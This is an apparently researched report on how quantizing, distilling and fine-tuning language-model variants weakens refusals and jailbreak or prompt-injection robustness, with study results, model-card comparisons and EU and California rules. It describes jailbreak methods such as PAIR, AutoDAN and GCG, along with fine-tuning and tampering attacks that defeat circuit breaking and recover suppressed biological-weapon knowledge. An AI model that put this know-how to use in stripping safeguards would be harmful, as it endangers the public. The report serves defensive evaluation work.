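The smaller Qwen3-1.7B seemed to do far worse. Its harmful compliance on 450 SORRY-Bench prompts rose from 56.67% at 16 bits to 77.56% at INT4, compared with about 60% for both INT8 and AWQ. But 42% of its INT4 responses were incoherent, meaning that more than 30% of their three-word sequences were repeats. Since only 58% were coherent, the judge must have counted at least 19.6% of all responses as both incoherent and compliant. Coherent harmful answers made up at most 58% of INT4 responses, compared with at least 53.6% at 16 bits. The audit's results therefore don't establish whether the small model's refusals weakened or its language broke down. Its score on a programming test fell from 41.46% to 9.15%, which suggests general damage.

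Agnihotri and colleagues also found that some inputs draw more harmful answers from the INT4 copy of Qwen3-4B but not from the original.

The audit covers one model family and has no repeated runs. Its results support testing each quantized version separately, but the differences it measured are too uncertain to rank the methods.

### Why the studies disagree

Some earlier work found quantization mostly harmless. Hong and colleagues tested three models with 13 billion parameters on eight aspects of trustworthiness, including toxicity, privacy, fairness and ethics. They concluded that 4-bit models kept the original's trustworthiness, while 3-bit models often lost a significant part of it. Halving the size of Llama 2 Chat by quantization changed its scores by less than 3 points, but pruning away half of its weights lowered its ethics score by 15 to 40 points and its toxicity score by 10 to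 32, depending on the pruning method.

*UNICOMP* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) compares pruning, quantization and distillation. Its safety score combines resistance to jailbreaks, refusal of misuse, and willingness to answer harmless requests that sound dangerous. The table shows how much of the original model's score each compressed model kept.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
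| AWQ, 4-bit weights | 98% | 93% |
| GPTQ, 4-bit weights | 84% | 87% |
| SmoothQuant, 8-bit weights and activations | 102% | 96% |
| Wanda, half the weights pruned | 101% | 77% |
| SparseGPT, half the weights pruned | 101% | 78% |
| Distillation to about half the size | 84–86% | 72% |

Pruning harmed Qwen's safety much more than quantization did, but this wasn't true for Llama. Another version of Llama, pruned in a pattern that suits graphics chips, kept 96% of its safety score but solved only 4.4% of school maths problems, down from 76.8%. Its high safety score may mainly reflect its inability to give useful answers. Across 17 combinations of method and model, von Rad and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.04) between how much ability and how much safety a compressed model kept.

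Kadadekar found much larger losses in smaller models. The study covers six models with up to about 7 billion parameters, in AWQ, GPTQ and several versions of GGUF, a file format often used to run models on personal computers. A judge model scored the answers to measure refusal rates. The GGUF versions' rates changed by at most 3 percentage points at roughly 4 bits or more, 8 points at 3 bits and 16 points at 2 bits. The largest changes for AWQ and GPTQ, both at 4 bits, were 57 and 51 points. The number of bits matters within a method, but two methods with a similar number of bits can have very different effects. GGUF models usually run in different software from AWQ and GPTQ models, which may account for part of the gap.

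Ordinary quality tests missed many of these losses. Kadadekar identified them with a separate measure, direct refusal, which gives somewhat different figures from the judge's score. The AWQ version of the 1-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 scored 8 points higher than the original on similarity to reference answers, but its direct refusal rate fell by 62 points. Seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ versions kept their quality but lost at least 12 points on direct refusal. A second judge relabelled 11,470 answers and confirmed all the dangerous cases.

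Model size explains part of the disagreement. AWQ cut direct refusal by 62 points in the 1-billion-parameter Llama and 23 points in the 3-billion one, but von Rad and colleagues' 8-billion Llama lost only 2% of its safety score. *Smaller = Weaker?* (2025) found the opposite pattern in 12 code-writing models attacked with altered prompts. Those with 1 to 3 billion parameters generally became more robust after quantization, while larger ones tended to become less robust. The study measured whether the models still wrote correct code, so its results don't predict refusals.

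The choice of measure accounts for some of the remaining differences. In *Aligned but Fragile* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), quantizing Llama-3-8B's weights to 4 bits raised its rate of harmful answers on HarmBench from 10.7% to 21.0%. The rate nearly doubled, although retention was still 88% (79.0 ÷ 89.3). Quantizing the activations to 4 bits as well raised the rate to 25.7%.

Replaying attacks found on the original model can also make a quantized copy look safer than it is. *HarmLevelBench* (Belkhiter, Zizzo and Maffeis, 2024) attacked Vicuna 13B with 56 harmful requests, replayed the prompts from the successful methods on an AWQ copy, and then searched for new attacks on the copy. People judged the answers.

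| Attack | Success on the original | Replayed on the AWQ copy | Fresh on the AWQ copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, in which another model keeps rewriting the request | 94.6% | 66.1% | 85.7% |
| AutoDAN, which evolves prompts by trial and error | 100% | 71.4% | 92.9% |
| GCG, which uses gradients to find an added string | 92.9% | 42.9% | 66.1% |

Belkhiter and colleagues conclude that quantization generally improves robustness to transferred attacks. But new attacks generated against the quantized copy recovered much of the lost success. The new GCG attack still did worse on the copy than on the original, perhaps because quantization made the gradients less useful. The result for PAIR depended on how success was judged. A program that looked for refusal phrases put PAIR's success at 98.2% on the copy and 92.9% on the original, whereas human judges found it more successful on the original.

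The success rate of plain requests rose from 33.9% (19 requests) to 44.6% (25 requests) on the AWQ copy. The copy may therefore have become worse at refusing plain requests while some jailbreaks became less effective, though a difference of six requests could be chance.

A developer can reasonably expect 8-bit weights to change robustness only slightly, but should expect problems at 3 bits or fewer. At 4 bits, the effect depends too much on the method and the model to predict without testing.

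### Repairing a quantized model

The most direct repair is to use more precision where refusals depend on it. Xu and colleagues quantize the cache one layer at a time to find the layer where rounding flips the most refusals. They then compare a single range for the whole layer with a separate range for each channel, meaning each dimension of the stored values:

$$\mathrm{PCR} = 1 - \frac{\text{flip rate with separate ranges}}{\text{flip rate with one range}}$$

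A high value means large values in other channels stretched the range and left too little precision for the refusal signal, as the weight of 3.8 did in the rounding example, so smaller groups can help. A low value means smaller groups won't help, so the developer should keep the critical layers at 16 bits. If many layers are affected, the model may need both changes. The procedure takes about 35 minutes on a graphics chip, requires no retraining, and recovered up to 97% of the lost refusals. These results are for the cache, and developers would have to test separately whether the diagnosis also works for weights.

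Safety-aware calibration adds harmful requests and their refusals to the calibration text, so that quantization accounts for errors on them. *Q-realign* (2026) combines quantization with a further step to restore safety. It isn't clear how much changing the calibration text can achieve on its own. When von Rad and colleagues calibrated with reasoning problems, a pruned Llama's score on school maths rose from 36.9% to 55%, but quantized models did not improve significantly. They did not try calibrating with refusals.

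Retraining can restore robustness only if the training data tests robustness. For image classifiers, adversarial training during quantization worked, but Li, Meng and colleagues estimate that it took about seven times as long as ordinary training. Their distillation method needed no attacks during training, and with just 1% of the training images the 4-bit network still reached 43.42% robust accuracy. The method had to start from the hardened weights, since starting from ordinary ones gave only 19.40%. For attacks that place a conspicuous patch on the image, *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (2025) reports that adversarial training designed for quantized networks limited attack success to 23.7% at 2 bits.

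Panferov and colleagues quantized their Apertus models with a short training run that also contained no attacks. A developer who quantizes a hardened language model this way should test it as carefully as they would a distilled student, especially if the model has also been fine-tuned.

A developer can also prepare a model for rounding in advance. Liu and colleagues first give the model 100 steps of ordinary safety training, then a few steps that reward tolerance to weight noise. Each of these later steps shifts the weights θ slightly in a random direction v and then in the opposite direction, and compares the loss L on safety data:

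$$g = \frac{L(\theta + \beta v) - L(\theta - \beta v)}{2\beta}\, v$$

Here β is the size of the shift and g is the estimated gradient. Because the loss is measured at shifted weights, training favours weights that can change slightly without the model ceasing to refuse. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B gave harmful answers on HarmBench.

| Precision | Original model | After safety training | After noise training of selected layers | After noise training of all layers |
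|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights | 21.0% | 9.0% | 9.0% | 6.7% |
| 4-bit weights and activations | 25.7% | 14.7% | 12.3% | 14.0% |

Most of the improvement came from the ordinary safety training. The noise training added a little more and increased training time by only 13%. Liu and colleagues recommend concentrating the noise training on the layers most sensitive to noise, but with 4-bit weights, applying it to all layers gave the lower rate. The safety training also reduced the 4-bit model's average accuracy on 11 general tests from 65.3% to 62.7%. Those tests don't measure whether the model began to refuse harmless requests.

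If the developer can't change the weights, a separate program can screen requests before they reach the model. *MOMAT* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector for quantized models on phones and other small devices. It compares each request with stored harmful and harmless examples, and returns a prepared safe response if the request looks harmful. This protects a product whose maker controls the software, but it doesn't strengthen the model's own refusals.

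## Fine-tuning a variant for its job

Developers usually fine-tune a small variant for one job, because this can make it much more accurate. In *AQUA-LLM* (Gungor, Sood and colleagues, 2025), fine-tuning six small language models on cybersecurity questions raised their average accuracy on one test from 70% to 99%. But fine-tuning on data that contains no attacks or harmful requests can make a model less robust, even when the training loss looks normal.

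The reason is that every behaviour shares the same weights. Let L_task be the loss on the new data, and L_safe the loss on a behaviour the developer wants to keep, such as refusing harmful requests. A gradient step of size η on the new task changes L_safe by approximately

$$L_{\text{safe}}(\theta - \eta\nabla L_{\text{task}}) - L_{\text{safe}}(\theta) \approx -\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{safe}}\cdot\nabla L_{\text{task}}$$

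If the two gradients point in partly opposite directions, the step makes the model worse at refusing. For example, a task gradient of (1, 2) and a safety gradient of (1, −1) have a dot product of −1, so a step of 0.01 raises L_safe by 0.01. Safety training includes examples of refusals that would correct this drift, but ordinary task data contains none, so the drift can build up over many steps.

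### Retraining a hardened image classifier

The earlier layers of a classifier turn an image into a list of features, and the last layer turns the features into class scores. A new task has new classes, so the developer must replace at least the last layer. In *Adversarially robust transfer learning*, Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019) tested how many layers of a hardened network they could retrain on unaltered images without losing robustness. Robustness held when they retrained only the final layers, but dropped suddenly as they retrained earlier ones too. They concluded that most of a hardened network's robustness lies in its features.

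They then moved a network hardened on CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10. In some runs they retrained every layer but added a penalty for changing the features:

$$L(\theta, x, y) + \lambda\,\|z_\theta(x) - z_0(x)\|_2$$

Here z_θ(x) denotes the network's current features for image x, z₀(x) denotes the hardened parent's features for the same image, and λ sets the penalty's strength. The attack was 20-step PGD with a limit of 8/255.

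| Training on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 72.05% | 17.70% |
| All layers, almost no penalty (λ = 0.0000001) | 89.07% | 0.61% |
| All layers, λ = 0.0025 | 81.90% | 15.42% |
| All layers, λ = 0.005 | 79.35% | 17.61% |
| Direct adversarial training | 87.25% | 45.84% |

Retraining every layer with almost no penalty destroyed the robustness. With the penalty weight λ at 0.005, the network was as robust as the one with only a new last layer, and 7 percentage points more accurate on unaltered images.

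When fine-tuning changes the task, it is better to compare the variant with a model hardened directly on the new task than with its parent. The network with a new last layer had 17.70% robust accuracy on its ten-class task, which is 39% of the 45.84% reached by a model hardened directly on that task. Comparing it with the parent's 22.76% on CIFAR-100 would put retention at a misleading 78%, because telling ten classes apart is easier than telling a hundred apart.

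However, adversarial fine-tuning needs a lot of data. With very few images per class, Shafahi and colleagues got better robustness and accuracy by retraining only the last layer of a hardened ImageNet model than by adversarially fine-tuning the whole model. With more images, adversarial fine-tuning gave more robustness.

Later work with larger networks confirms the pattern. In *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*, Hua, Gu and colleagues (2023) started with a Swin Transformer, an image network, adversarially trained on ImageNet. They fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10 and on Caltech256, which has about 250 classes of object photographs. One method was LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to some of them. They tested robustness with a 10-step PGD attack at 8/255.

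| Part retrained | Training images | Caltech256, unaltered | Caltech256, attacked | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All layers | Unaltered | 87.89% | 0.16% | 98.66% | 0.92% |
| LoRA | Unaltered | 87.24% | 1.49% | 98.49% | 13.51% |
| Last layer | Unaltered | 85.01% | 47.10% | 90.33% | 21.91% |
| All layers | Attacked | 77.35% | 49.13% | 93.02% | 59.12% |
| Last layer | Attacked | 81.79% | 54.47% | 84.16% | 37.30% |

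On Caltech256, training only a new last layer lowered ordinary accuracy by 3 points and kept nearly as much robustness as adversarial fine-tuning of the whole network. On CIFAR-10, it kept far less. Hua and colleagues attribute the difference to how well the parent's features suit the new images. A developer can check this with little compute by comparing accuracy on ordinary images. If a new last layer is much less accurate than full fine-tuning, it will probably also be much less robust than is achievable on the task. *CARTL* (2021) reports that in such cases, retraining the last few layers instead of only one can raise both accuracy and robustness.

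LoRA changes few weights, but it protected the classifier poorly. It can still distort the features, whereas a new last layer leaves them alone.

Starting from a hardened parent helps even if the developer repeats adversarial training on the new task. When all layers were adversarially fine-tuned, a hardened ImageNet model reached robust accuracies of 49.13% on Caltech256 and 59.12% on CIFAR-10, compared with 34.77% and 51.79% for an ordinary one. Hua and colleagues got the best results by adversarially training the last layer first and then the rest of the network. Across five data sets, this order raised average robust accuracy by 2.44 points and ordinary accuracy by 3.88.

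Adversarial fine-tuning need not take a lot of compute. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) compared training on single-step attacks with training on PGD, which takes more compute. On Caltech256, peak robustness with single-step attacks was 0.3 points lower than with PGD at a perturbation limit of 8/255 and 3.2 points lower at 12/255. Robustness can still collapse partway through full fine-tuning on single-step attacks, so the developer has to monitor it and save the best version.

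These tests used PGD and similar attacks, not AutoAttack, so the true robust accuracies may be somewhat lower. Fine-tuning can also mask gradients. When Shafahi and colleagues trained five extra layers on top of the features of a network not trained for robustness, its robust accuracy appeared to be 6.61% under PGD, but an attack on the raw scores reduced it to zero.

### Harmless data and lost refusals

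Language models can lose refusals in the same way. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two chat models on popular sets of ordinary instructions, for one pass each. They also trained one of the models to answer questions about images. They then sent each model 330 plain harmful requests and counted the answers that a GPT-4 judge gave the highest harm score.

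| Model | Training data | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca (instructions) | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| | Dolly (instructions) | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7B chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| | LLaVA-Instruct (images and text) | 0% | 18.8% |

Larger update steps and smaller batches generally weakened robustness more, but extra passes through the data did not always weaken it further. After fine-tuning, requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently more likely to succeed than others, so an average over all categories can hide a serious loss in one.

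Tests with plain requests don't measure how a model behaves under attack. In *Fine-Tuning, Quantization, and LLMs*, Kumar and colleagues (2024) compared foundation models from the Mistral, Llama, Qwen and MosaicML families with fine-tuned and quantized variants. Fine-tuning generally made jailbreaks more successful, while the effect of quantization varied. The fine-tuned models in *AQUA-LLM* also became easier to jailbreak on average, although their training data consisted of multiple-choice questions.

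### Whether hardened language models stay hardened

All of these models had learned to refuse through general safety training. The evidence so far suggests that adversarial training does not produce a more durable defence.

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) tested ways of suppressing knowledge related to biological weapons in Llama-3-8B. Circuit breaking trains the model to divert its activations when the subject comes up. Another method combines unlearning, which trains a model to lose specific knowledge, with latent adversarial training. Latent adversarial training perturbs the activations during training to help the suppression hold under attack. A third method, TAR, was designed to survive changes to the weights. The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice questions, where guessing would score about 25%.

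| Defence | No attack | Strongest attack on the prompt | Strongest attack on the model itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Unlearning with latent adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Prompt attacks failed almost completely against circuit breaking, but attacks that changed the model recovered nearly all the suppressed knowledge. Fine-tuning was especially effective and never needed more than 16 steps or 128 examples. TAR held up best, but the model's text was often not fluent. Some fine-tuning runs used biology papers, so the last column overstates the effect of ordinary fine-tuning.

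*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested the effect of harmless fine-tuning alone. It fine-tuned models on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and then tested the same kind of biological knowledge. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, with or without latent adversarial training. Models whose developers had filtered the dangerous material out of the original training data showed no change in this knowledge. This is strong evidence that harmless fine-tuning can accidentally restore suppressed knowledge, but not knowledge the model never acquired.

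A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt. Circuit breaking prevented this, and combining it with filtering gave the broadest protection. But every model failed when the attacker both fine-tuned it on biology papers and supplied the information in the prompt.

Refusals could behave differently from suppressed knowledge. The tampering experiments also included eight versions of Llama-3-8B trained to refuse robustly, two of them with circuit breaking and latent adversarial training. All eight were vulnerable, but the attacks included training on examples of compliance with harmful requests, so we can't tell from them how many refusals would survive harmless fine-tuning alone. An adversarially trained chatbot's resistance may not last through fine-tuning, and developers should measure it again afterwards.

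### When a variant is both quantized and fine-tuned

Many variants go through more than one change. Gungor and colleagues compared four versions of each of six models: the original, a version quantized to 4 bits, a fine-tuned version, and a version with both changes. GPT-3.5 wrote 50 or 100 attacks for each version, all seeking help with cybercrime, and judged the answers. The attacks were jailbreaks by the user, though the paper calls them direct prompt injection.

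| Version | Average attack success, fine-tuned on CyberMetric | Average attack success, fine-tuned on CyberBench |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.25% | 52.25% |
| Quantized only | 77.92% | 77.92% |
| Fine-tuned only | 76.25% | 84.08% |
| Quantized, then fine-tuned | 71.58% | 64.58% |

If the losses simply added up, attack success in the CyberMetric column would reach 102%, which is impossible. A more realistic prediction assumes that each change removes a fixed share of the model's resistance. If R is the share of attacks that fail, with subscripts for the original (0), quantized (Q) and fine-tuned (F) versions, then

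$$R_{QF} = \frac{R_Q\,R_F}{R_0}$$

This gives 22.08 × 23.75 ÷ 47.75, or 11%, so the predicted attack success rate is 89%. For CyberBench it is 93%. The measured rates were well below both predictions, so the losses partly cancelled. Models with both changes were less vulnerable on average than those with either change alone, though still more vulnerable than the originals.

Gungor and colleagues suggest that quantization may act as regularization during fine-tuning, limiting how closely the model fits the new data. Differences in procedure could also explain the result. The models with both changes were trained with LoRA for only 60 steps, on weights already at 4 bits, and *AQUA-LLM* does not say whether the fine-tuned-only models trained for the same number of steps. If those models trained for longer, that may be why they lost more refusals. The experiment also doesn't cover the other common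 order, fine-tuning at full precision and then quantizing.

The losses from quantization alone also look unusually large. Attack success on Llama-3.1-8B rose from 5% to 80%, whereas von Rad and colleagues found that the same model kept 98% of its safety score with a different 4-bit method. The two studies used different rounding methods, attacks and judges, and results that vary this much are a poor basis for a general rule.

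When Li, Meng and colleagues combined 4-bit rounding of image classifiers with further training on unaltered images, the training caused all of the loss in robustness. Neither this experiment nor the earlier one supports predicting a variant's robustness from separate tests of each step, so developers need to test the finished variant. If it fails, testing the intermediate versions will show where the loss occurred.

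### Protective steps and their costs

The simplest protection is to mix refusals into the fine-tuning data. Qi and colleagues added safety examples to the Alpaca data for GPT-3.5 Turbo. When fine-tuned on Alpaca alone, the model answered 31.8% of harmful requests. Adding 250 safety examples reduced this to 21.8%, 500 to 19.7% and 1,000 to 22.1%. The best result recovered a little under half of the safety lost in fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues tested this only on plain harmful requests and didn't measure the effect on the model's usefulness.

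Limiting which weights change has stronger support for classifiers, where researchers tested it under attack. It lowers accuracy on the new task, from 3 points for Swin on Caltech256 to 8 on CIFAR-10 when only the last layer changes. Shafahi and colleagues' feature penalty reduces that loss. Language-model developers often use LoRA to save memory, but it shouldn't count as a safety measure. Gungor and colleagues used it for all their fine-tuning, and attack success still rose by 24 to 32 points in the unquantized models.

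Stopping early may also help. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) tracked an image model during fine-tuning on Caltech256. Its robust accuracy rose to about 25% after 400 steps, then fell to about 10%, while its accuracy on unaltered images reached about 90% within 1,000 steps. The parent was not adversarially trained and the attack could change each pixel by only 1/255, so an adversarially trained parent may show no such peak. Still, the experiment shows why a developer should save several versions during training and test each for robustness.

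A developer can also try to restore safety after fine-tuning with a short round of safety training. Liu and colleagues tested 100 steps of such training on Llama-3-8B. It took about 19 minutes and cut harmful answers on HarmBench at full precision from 10.7% to 6.7%, while average accuracy on general tests fell from 67.8% to 66.5%. However, they started from the standard chat model, not one that had lost refusals through fine-tuning, and they tested plain harmful requests rather than jailbreaks. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the training would restore a damaged variant's resistance to jailbreaks.

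Separate screening programs avoid the problem of changing weights. Kumar and colleagues found that well-implemented guardrails made jailbreaks much less successful.

Other methods try to make the parent's safety survive fine-tuning, even if someone deliberately trains the model on harmful examples to undo it. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) compared three such defences. All three models refused every harmful prompt before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on data that included harmful examples, one still refused 50% of harmful prompts and another refused 20%. Repeating the fine-tuning of the second model with identical settings gave 40%. Tests of the parent could not have revealed the difference between the defences, and a single fine-tuning run would have been too noisy to rank them.

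The protection also wears off quickly. In *HARC* (2026), a defence that changes a narrow part of the model's activations failed after about 160 harmful training examples, while circuit breaking lasted for about 400. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) puts the best result confirmed by outside testers at several hundred training steps, although defences are often reported to withstand thousands of examples. Spreading refusal over more of the network might help. *Addition by Subtraction* (Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, 2026) does this by disabling, during training, the neurons most important for refusal, but it excludes fine-tuning attacks from its threat model. A developer who publishes a variant's weights should therefore expect customers' own fine-tuning to weaken its refusals, even if the variant passed every test at release.

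## What developers and laws now require for derived models

OpenAI and Anthropic now publish separate robustness tests for their small models, while Google relies on a larger or earlier model for some safety evidence. Neither EU law nor California law requires developers to measure how much of a parent model's robustness a variant keeps.

### Which tests small models get

OpenAI's GPT-6 models come in several sizes, and Sol and Luna are cheaper alternatives to Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) is an October update to their system card, a developer's public account of a model's safety tests. It has sections on jailbreaks, multi-message jailbreaks, and prompt injection. The scores below come from 鲍's Chinese news article about the card, *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*.

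| Test | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping to higher-priority instructions under attack | 99.99% | 99.79% |
| Resisting indirect prompt injection | 97.13% | 95.80% |
| ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability | 82.62% | 44.66% |
| SEC-Bench Pro, another security test | 68.85% | 48.50% |

Indirect injection attacks succeeded 4.20% of the time against Luna and 2.87% against Sol, so an attacker would succeed 46% more often against the smaller model. The difference looks negligible when measured as resistance, because Luna's resistance is 98.6% of Sol's.

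The previous generation showed the opposite order. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that indirect injection succeeded on average 3.77% of the time against Sol, the largest of three models, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna, the smallest. These differences are all below one percentage point and may mean little, but they don't support the assumption that the smaller model is always weaker.

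The scores also don't measure how much robustness Luna inherited. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* says both were trained with "similar methods" to Astra, which doesn't establish that either was distilled from another model. According to 鲍, OpenAI trained both adversarially against injection, so Luna's resistance may come from that training instead.

OpenAI's system cards have given small models more space over time. The GPT-5 system card concentrated on two models and put evaluations of the others in an appendix. The *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026), which covers a later model, GPT-6.1 Terra, has its own sections on jailbreaks and prompt injection, but no separate section on jailbreaks over several messages.

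Anthropic tests its smallest current model, Claude Haiku 5.5, for both robustness and dangerous capabilities. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* that the larger Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 completed 67.6% and 46.1% of the challenges in simulated multi-stage cyberattacks, while a pre-release version of Haiku completed 3.3%. Haiku also refused about 82.6% of malicious requests when operating a computer, a higher rate than either larger model.

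Haiku did less well on prompt injection. It largely matched Anthropic's frontier models against attackers who adapted to it in coding and computer use, but in another test, by Gray Swan, it resisted injection less well than the two larger models. Most of its remaining weakness was in operating graphical interfaces. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* (2026) recommends the model for browsing and for helping larger models with coding, so an attacker may be able to influence a larger model's work through Haiku.

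Google also runs some tests on its small models themselves. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* describes red teaming by specialists outside the development team and child-safety evaluations with launch thresholds. But for dangerous capabilities, the *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* relies on results for the larger Gemini 3 Pro. Pro had reached none of Google's critical capability levels, the points at which a model could enable severe harm, and Flash was less capable. The supporting *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity, AI research and harmful manipulation, with exploratory work on misalignment.

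The reasoning is sound for capabilities if the smaller model is weaker in each dangerous field. A specialised variant may not be weaker, since fine-tuning can greatly improve a small model in one subject. The reasoning doesn't extend to refusals or resistance to prompt injection, because a less capable model can be easier to manipulate.

Some of Google DeepMind's model cards refer readers to earlier cards. *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* refers to the Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite card for known limitations and acceptable use. *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite* in turn refers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for that information and for its evaluation approach. *Gemini 3.7 Flash* refers to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card for known limitations and acceptable use. Reusing a description of the method is harmless if Google repeats the tests, but an outsider has to read several cards to find out which model a result belongs to.

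### What the published scores leave out

The model cards mostly compare a small model with the one it replaces. Anthropic compares Haiku 5.5 with Haiku 4.5, and Google compares Gemini 3.8 Flash with Gemini 3.7 Flash. These comparisons show customers whether the product has improved. To tell whether distillation or quantization made it less robust, customers would also need to know which model it was derived from and how that model scored under the same attacks.

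Numerical precision is another gap. The robustness part of OpenAI's October card has no section comparing different precisions. A company may test a model at 16 bits and serve it at 8 or 4, or change the precision after release. Different 8-bit formats can flip very different shares of a model's refusals, so "8-bit" alone doesn't adequately describe what a developer tested.

Other conditions affect the score too. Pogorelec reports that Haiku 5.5 gave a harmless response to 99.71% of harmful requests with a near-final version of the Claude.ai system prompt, the standing instructions Anthropic adds to each conversation. Without a system prompt, the model did worse than its predecessor in longer conversations about weapons. Companies that build on the model through Anthropic's API choose their own system prompt, so the 99.71% may not apply to their products. Most of Anthropic's tests also left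 out the safeguards it adds in production, so those results describe the model alone, not the whole service.

Laboratories also publish different amounts of detail about prompt injection. VentureBeat found in a mid-2026 comparison that Anthropic reported results for Opus 4.8 in four settings and showed how attack success rose with repeated attempts, up to 200 in some tests. OpenAI gave a single score in one setting for GPT-5.5. Google had published no injection evaluation for Gemini 3, although its researchers had described such tests in detail for Gemini 2.5. OpenAI has since disclosed more in its results for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6.

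### When a laboratory's own rules call for a new assessment

The leading laboratories have voluntary frameworks that set out when they must assess a model for severe risks. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a dangerous level of capability that existing safeguards don't address. A distilled model counts if it shows an unexpectedly large gain in capability. Releasing a model's weights or letting customers fine-tune it can also count if that means the earlier assessment no longer applies.

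A smaller or cheaper version therefore doesn't require a full assessment just because it is new. OpenAI has assessed its small models anyway and sometimes given them the same classification as the large ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats Sol, Terra and Luna all as "High" in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, with safeguards adapted to each model. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Luna the same two ratings as GPT-6 Sol, although Luna scored about half as high on ExploitBench.

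Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once used numerical thresholds to determine when a model needed a comprehensive assessment. Version 2.2, from May 2025, required one when a model was notably more capable than the last one assessed, which meant either a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure that also counts better training methods) or six months of accumulated improvements from fine-tuning and similar techniques. A smaller copy of a model would seldom have met either condition.

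Anthropic has since rewritten the policy and lists version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026, as the newest. Its recent testing goes beyond what the old trigger required. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 states that the model doesn't advance the company's capability frontier, but still describes tests of its overall risk. These tests found very low alignment risk, though higher than for earlier Sonnet models. Anthropic could have missed that difference if it had relied on a more capable model's results.

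Testing a model's capabilities separately can also justify lighter safeguards. In October 2025, Anthropic placed Claude Haiku 4.5 under its ASL-2 safety standard because tests had shown only limited risk of the model helping someone make weapons of mass destruction (*Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5*). Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1 had to meet the stricter ASL-3. Since this decision was based on the model's capabilities, a developer still has to test separately whether the model refuses harmful requests under adversarial attack.

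### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, and stricter ones on providers whose models pose systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU. These duties began to apply on 2 August 2025. The Act lets the European Commission enforce them, including by fines, from 2 August 2026.

Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, a model is normally general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute as posing such a risk.

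The guidelines treat a model's life as starting with its large pre-training run, the initial training on a broad collection of data. Whatever the provider does to the model afterwards is part of the same model's life. If someone else modifies the model, that person becomes the provider of the modified version when

$$C_{\text{modification}} > \tfrac{1}{3}\, C_{\text{original}}$$

where C is the number of operations used in training. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the limit is a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model. For a model without systemic risk, the new provider's duties cover only the modification.

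Few fine-tuners will reach this limit. Suppose a developer trained a model on 15 trillion tokens. A company that fine-tunes all the model's weights on 100 million tokens would need 50,000 times as much data to reach a third of the original compute. The Commission's threshold is easy to calculate, but a very short fine-tuning run that falls far below it can undo a model's robustness.

The EU's Code of Practice, also from July 2025, gives more detailed rules for models with systemic risk. It is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Signatories must do a full risk assessment before release, normally including evaluations by independent outsiders. They can skip the outside evaluations for a particular risk if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. The reference model will normally have been through the same full assessment, with its risks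 judged acceptable, and the developer must know enough about its design and safeguards to make the comparison.

The new model must then meet three conditions:

- The developer doesn't foresee any materially different way for the model to cause the harm.
- On relevant lightweight benchmarks, the model scores no higher than the reference, apart from a negligible margin of error.
- No known difference in design, capabilities, tendencies, uses or safeguards could foreseeably increase the risk, and the developer has no other reasonable grounds to expect an increase.

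If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or carry out the full assessment.

A small variant will often meet the second condition because it is less capable. The third is harder to meet, since distillation, quantization and fine-tuning can all weaken refusals. A developer that never tests the variant may not know of any difference in its safeguards, but the published experiments give it reasonable grounds to look for one. The Code doesn't set a minimum for how much robustness the variant must retain or require a separate jailbreak test for this purpose.

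### California

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presumed systemic risk. The count includes the original training and any later fine-tuning or other material modification by the developer.

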